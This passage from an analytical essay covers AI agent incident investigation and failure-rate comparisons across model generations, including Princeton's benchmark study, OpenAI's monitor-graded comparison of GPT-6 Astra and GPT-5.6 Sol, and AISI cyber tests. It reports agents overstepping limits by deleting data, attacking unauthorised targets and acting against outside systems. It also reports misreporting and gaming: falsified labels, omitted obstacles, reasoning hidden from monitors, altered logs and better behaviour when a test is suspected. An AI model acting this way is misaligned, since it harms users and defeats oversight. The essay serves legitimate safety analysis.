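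Investigating the cause of an AI incident without assigning blame would be harder. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a proposal to make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Such a law would give companies a strong reason to take precautions, but also a reason not to record near misses. Punishment and confidential reporting coexist in aviation, but only because Congress and the FAA protected the people who report.

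The NTSB also hands the lead to the FBI when the government decides that somebody crashed an aircraft deliberately. An agent that breaks into a company doesn't fit this arrangement well. The act looks like a crime, but nobody at OpenAI intended it, and treating it as a crime would shift attention away from how training and monitoring failed and toward who should be charged.

Some people also doubt that government could find enough experts, since most of them work for AI companies. Freedman and Hadfield reply that organisations such as METR and the large audit firms already have much of the expertise. That is probably enough for a handful of investigations a year, but six days at OpenAI occupied three of the best-qualified people available, and answering METR's list of questions would take a team months.

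These objections are good reasons for a board that investigates only a few incidents, publishes early findings and protects confidential material, but weaker arguments for the present arrangement, in which the company that caused an incident decides who examines it, which days they look at and how long they have.

### Full logs and repeat runs

People investigating an AI agent's failure have one large advantage over air accident investigators, because an agent usually leaves a step-by-step log of what it read, what commands it gave and what it wrote while working out what to do. A cockpit voice recorder captures only sound, and pilots don't explain their reasoning aloud as they fly.

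Investigators can also run the agent again, which lets them test a suspected cause more directly than crash investigators usually can. Nobody can repeat a plane crash, but a developer can put the same model in a copy of the same situation 1,000 times. Suppose an agent deletes a live database in 30 of 1,000 runs. Investigators then remove an instruction to finish the job that night, and the agent deletes the database in only three of the next 1,000. They have shown that the instruction contributed and measured how much it raised the deletion rate.

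Rerunning an agent to investigate a failure works less well when the failure is rare. If an agent makes a mistake once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 repeat runs have about a 10% chance of producing it. The situation may also be hard to recreate, because websites change and other people's systems are off limits. In the Hugging Face intrusion, hundreds of agents influenced one another, so rerunning one agent might not reproduce what it did.

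Logs can also be unreliable. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents in that intrusion put considerable effort into altering records of their own activity. Logs need to be kept where the agent can't change them, as flight data is in an aircraft's recorders. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its behaviour. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep their data, so a failure at one of those customers may leave the developer with no log.

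Repeating a run also requires the original model. Developers withdraw old versions, and outsiders can't run them without the company's permission. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the bill would make companies preserve a model's weights and operational records, much as airlines must preserve wreckage. But that duty would begin only after a government emergency order, and a company that discovered a failure months after it happened, as Anthropic did, might already have deleted the evidence.

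## Failure rates and severity across agent generations

Airbus can compare generations of jets because each flew for decades. AI models aren't in service long enough for that, so researchers usually compare them by giving old and new models the same tasks and recording the failures. Several groups did this in 2026 and graded the failures by severity. They mostly found that newer models fail less often, but they disagree about the most severe failures.

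### Fifteen models on the same tasks

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which must browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service agent, talks to simulated customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

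Each model attempted every task five times. The group also reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail and changed details such as date formats. A language model assessed safety by checking the record of each task for broken rules. On τ-bench, the agent had to avoid unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, check customers' identities, and resist customers who tried to talk it out of the airline's policy.

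Two scores summarise the violations:

compliance = share of tasks with no violation

harm score = 1 − average weight of the violations

The harm score uses the same weights as the group's safety score, from 0.25 to 1, and a task with several violations gets the weight of the worst one. Only tasks with a violation count towards the harm score, so it measures how severe violations are regardless of how often they happen. Despite its name, a higher harm score means less severe violations.

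Recent models broke the rules much less often than earlier ones, and the most capable model from each company complied best. Most remaining violations were of low or medium severity, and severe ones were rare. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Consistency barely improved. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency score for that task is

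(2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency score is 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Even the newest models scored only modestly, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The Princeton group suspects that large models can approach a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more. An agent that gets a task right 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of getting it right five times in a row, so a customer can learn little about its reliability from one successful trial.

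Newer models also became better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches their success rate more closely. But an agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence scores still don't show a supervisor which tenth to check. This matters because a person can stop a wrong refund before it goes out only if something prompts them to look. On GAIA, the models' ability to tell their successes from their failures did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

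The study's evidence is weakest on severe violations because it has so few runs. Each model made five attempts at 26 tasks, for a total of 130 runs. By the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in 130 runs could still commit one in every 43 runs, and the true limit is higher because the five attempts at a task are not independent. The study therefore can't show whether severe violations fell from one in 1,000 runs to one in 10,000, or the reverse.

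The grader was also a language model and can make mistakes, although it judged all 15 models the same way. The group tested each benchmark with only one agent program, and another might give different results. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and neither included attacks.

### Why the average failure can get worse

Suppose an agent has 100 minor failures, each doing one unit of harm, and one severe failure that does 100 units. Its developer then fixes 90 of the minor failures and nothing else.

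| | Minor failures | Severe failures | Total harm | Average harm per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 100 | 1 | 200 | 2 |
| Newer version | 10 | 1 | 110 | 10 |

The average failure is now five times worse, but only because most of the minor failures are gone. The agent does no new kind of harm, and its total harm has fallen by 45%.

The Princeton scores would change in a similar way. If the minor failures count as low severity and the severe one as high, the harm score drops from 0.74 to 0.68 even though the agent improves. This is a good reason to read the harm score only alongside compliance, and the group's safety score combines the two. But the safety score overstates the improvement. It treats a severe failure as only four times as bad as a minor one, so the harm it measures falls by about 87%, while the true harm falls by 45%. An agent could look much safer on this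 score mainly because it had stopped making trivial mistakes.

A developer can avoid both problems by counting severe failures separately and dividing by the number of tasks. In the example, that rate hasn't changed.

### Two OpenAI models on 54,218 tasks

OpenAI came close to this kind of count when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Both models received the conversation up to the last step of each task and completed that step. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so nothing the agents did affected real systems. An automatic monitor then graded any misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

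Levels 1 and 2 cover minor misbehaviour, such as overstating how well the work went. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's or company's wishes.

| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
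|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks | 30% |
| Level 3 | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) | 53% |
| Level 4 | None | None | |

Both minor and severe misbehaviour were less common in the newer model. Severe misbehaviour fell by a larger factor, just as serious crashes fell by a larger factor than minor ones when Waymo's cars replaced human drivers. If a minor failure does one unit of harm and a severe one does 100, the average harm per failure fell from about 1.7 to 1.5 units, and total harm fell by 40%.

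The counts are large enough to show that severe failures became rarer, but too small to estimate the reduction precisely. If the flags are independent, counts of 34 and 73 are compatible with a true reduction of about 30% to 70%. The lower end matches the fall in minor failures, so the evidence that severe failures fell faster than minor ones is borderline.

Using the same tasks for both models keeps differences in task difficulty from skewing the comparison. If OpenAI had compared Astra's first month of use with Sol's, staff might have given Astra harder work, and the failure rates would have reflected the work as well as the model. But a comparison on old tasks can't show what happens when people give a better model more ambitious jobs.

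A more serious doubt is that Astra may have fewer flags partly because the monitor missed some of its failures. The monitor judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there and better at controlling what it writes. This matters less for level 3 than for subtler problems, because deleting data shows up in an agent's commands, whatever it writes in its reasoning.

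Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This exclusion can miss tasks where a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

Astra did worse than Sol in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials more often. A search alone may do no harm, but it will sometimes turn up credentials that nobody meant the agent to have. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found while working on something else.

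In a different test, OpenAI put its models in simulated offices with email, web browsing and sales software. It wrote the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The models had instructions on when to ask the user for approval, as they do by default for customers.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
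| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 8.4% | 1.4% | 83% |
| Unauthorised disclosure of data | 8.8% | 4.5% | 49% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 7.4% | 4.3% | 42% |

Data leaks and unauthorised transactions are among the hardest failures to undo, and although both became rarer, they declined the least. This gives some support to the idea that the failures left after an improvement are the worse ones.

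The test also shows that better instructions can reduce failures without a new model. Sol's overall rate was 18.8% without the approval instructions, and adding them more than halved it. They made little difference to Astra, whose rate was 3.4% without them.

### A test where the newer model did worse

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared the same two models in September 2026 and got the opposite result. In simulations of difficult cybersecurity tasks, it recorded whether a model took a particular severe action against targets outside its assigned task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none. The model's usual cyber safeguards were off. On its website, AISI describes the finding as more frequent unsanctioned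 activity than in previous OpenAI models.

Some of OpenAI's own tests look similar. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. In another, the models ran into a warning or an access restriction during office work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also checked whether the models would falsify data in a simulated research project.

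| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, office work | Working around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI, hacking problems | Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Apollo Research | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI, simulated cyber tasks | Severe action outside the task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

All of these tests except AISI's show a large improvement, but AISI's result may not be an outlier. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI trained Astra with penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions in general. OpenAI did not train the model on the planted-target test itself, but it wrote that test in response to the intrusion. AISI based its test on other cases in which models had acted outside their tasks. A developer's own tests tend to cover the failures it already knows about, so a model may improve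 on them without improving on failures nobody has yet thought to test.

The failure rate also depends on the model's instructions. In an earlier round of AISI's tests, which OpenAI reported in Astra's system card, the model took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. This thirtyfold difference is much larger than the difference between Astra and Sol. Customers who write clear limits can expect far fewer such failures, but many won't think to rule out things they never imagined an agent would do.

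Ability matters as well. AISI's figures are for completed actions, so a model has to attempt one and also be good enough to finish it:

rate of completed actions = chance of trying × chance of succeeding after trying

Suppose both models try to misbehave in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeds in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97.3%. The completed rates would be 6.3% and 29.2%, the same as AISI's figures, even though Astra is no more inclined to misbehave than Sol. The attempt and success rates are invented, and AISI did find that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate. But the example shows how a more capable model can cause more severe failures without trying to misbehave more often.

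Other tests show how quickly this ability is growing. In a later AISI exercise, models had to take control of part of a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. Safeguards were again off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The exercise measures whether models can take such actions when told to, not how often they take them unprompted. But an agent that could not complete such an action in 2025 posed no risk of doing it by mistake, even if it behaved badly.

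The main objection to AISI's test is that the models may have known it was a simulation. Astra often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If it takes severe actions only when it rightly believes nothing is real, the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of how it behaves in real systems. But models can mistake real systems for simulations. OpenAI notes that other developers' models have described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting on real systems. AISI reports that in one of its tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and one model took 17 of the 19 actions.

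Test awareness may have made Astra look too dangerous in AISI's test, but it may also have made Astra look too safe in Apollo's. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would also have low rates.

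### Improvement from version to version

The improvement did not continue in the next two Astra versions. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance making the model more persistent against keeping it within its limits.

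That trade-off probably best explains why failures might become rarer but larger. An agent that gives up easily leaves many tasks unfinished, which is mostly harmless. One that keeps trying finishes more tasks but is also more likely to look for a way around an obstacle that somebody put there for a reason. If developers reward persistence, they may exchange many small failures for a few serious ones. Astra's improvement on most tests suggests that training can reduce both kinds of failure at once, though GPT-6.1 suggests that it doesn't always.

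OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, when it released the next version. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them and because the newer models pose harder problems.

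Not reporting an obstacle is a minor failure by most standards, but it can make other failures worse. If an agent reports a database move as finished without mentioning that it skipped 3,000 records, the company may delete the old database and permanently lose records that somebody could have moved in an hour.

### More tasks for a more reliable agent

A failure rate can also fall while total harm rises, because people use better agents more. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a day and fails severely once in every 1,000. A new version fails a tenth as often, and its customers give it fifty times as much work:

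| | Tasks a day | Severe failure rate | Severe failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Newer version | 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |

If each failure does the same harm, total harm is five times higher. To keep total harm level, the failure rate would have had to fall by the same factor that use rose, to 1 in 50,000.

Whether that matters depends on who bears the harm. A customer who gives the new agent the same work as before has a tenth as many severe failures, and one who gives it fifty times as much work presumably benefits more too. But a bank that recovers mistaken payments, or a hosting company that restores deleted databases, handles failures from every customer, so it will see five times as many and may not share in the benefits. Regulators have the same problem, since they are responsible for total harm rather than any one agent's failure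 rate.

Newer agents can fail less often per action but more often per task, because they can work on a task for hours and a longer task gives them more chances to fail. Suppose an older agent takes 20 actions per task and fails severely once in 10,000 actions, and a newer one takes 400 actions per task and fails severely once in 50,000. The rate per action has fallen by 80%, while the rate per task has risen from 0.2% to 0.8%. Reporting only the rate per action would mislead a customer who pays by the task.

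Researchers who compare models on a fixed set of tasks deliberately leave out changes in how many tasks customers run, how long those tasks are and what the agents can reach. This makes the comparisons fair, but even a perfectly accurate one can't predict whether total harm will rise. Predicting that would also take this information, which the companies that have it don't publish.

### Are failures becoming rarer but larger?

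There is fairly good evidence that failures in ordinary work are becoming rarer. The Princeton study found fewer violations in recent models from three companies, and OpenAI found fewer at every level of severity that either model reached. The improvement is uneven, as GPT-6.1 showed, and much of the best evidence comes from a company testing its own product.

The evidence that failures are becoming more severe is harder to interpret, because people use the claim to mean different things. The average failure can become more severe just because minor failures disappear, which is no cause for concern. In OpenAI's large comparison, even the average severity fell.

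The evidence conflicts on whether severe failures are becoming more frequent per task. Their rate roughly halved in OpenAI's coding tasks but rose more than fourfold in AISI's cyber tasks. The coding tasks are much closer to what most customers do, so I expect them to be the better guide to a typical company's losses. AISI's test is more useful for judging what can happen when an agent has a hard goal, vague limits and no safeguards. Those conditions are rare, but the Hugging Face intrusion began under them.

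The best-supported claim is that the worst possible failure is becoming more severe. Newer models can complete harmful actions that older ones could not, and can do so faster and at lower cost. How often this leads to real harm depends as much on their safeguards and permissions as on the models themselves.

No published comparison measures how much damage a severe failure does. OpenAI's level 3 could include both deleting one forgotten folder and deleting a company's entire customer database, and its level 4 depends on whether the agent was following a broader plan, not on the amount of damage. The Princeton group uses three weights, and AISI recorded whether an action took place. These scales can't be converted into one another, which is partly why Pan and colleagues want standard severity classes for AI failures. News reports can't provide a reliable measure either, because the worst failures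 are the most likely to become public.

Even without knowing how much damage each severe failure does, we can calculate how much worse these failures would have to become to cancel an improvement. Astra had 34 severe flags and Sol had 73, so the total harm from severe failures would be unchanged if each of Astra's did about 2.1 times as much damage as each of Sol's. It would also be unchanged if people gave Astra about 2.1 times as many tasks, or if the damage per failure and the number of tasks both rose by about 47%.

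None of these increases is large. Under the heavy-tailed pattern in which the average loss grows with the square root of the largest possible loss, that maximum would have to rise only about 4.6-fold to cancel the improvement. A company that let its old agent spend up to $1,000 at a time and lets the new one spend up to $5,000 would lose the whole improvement.
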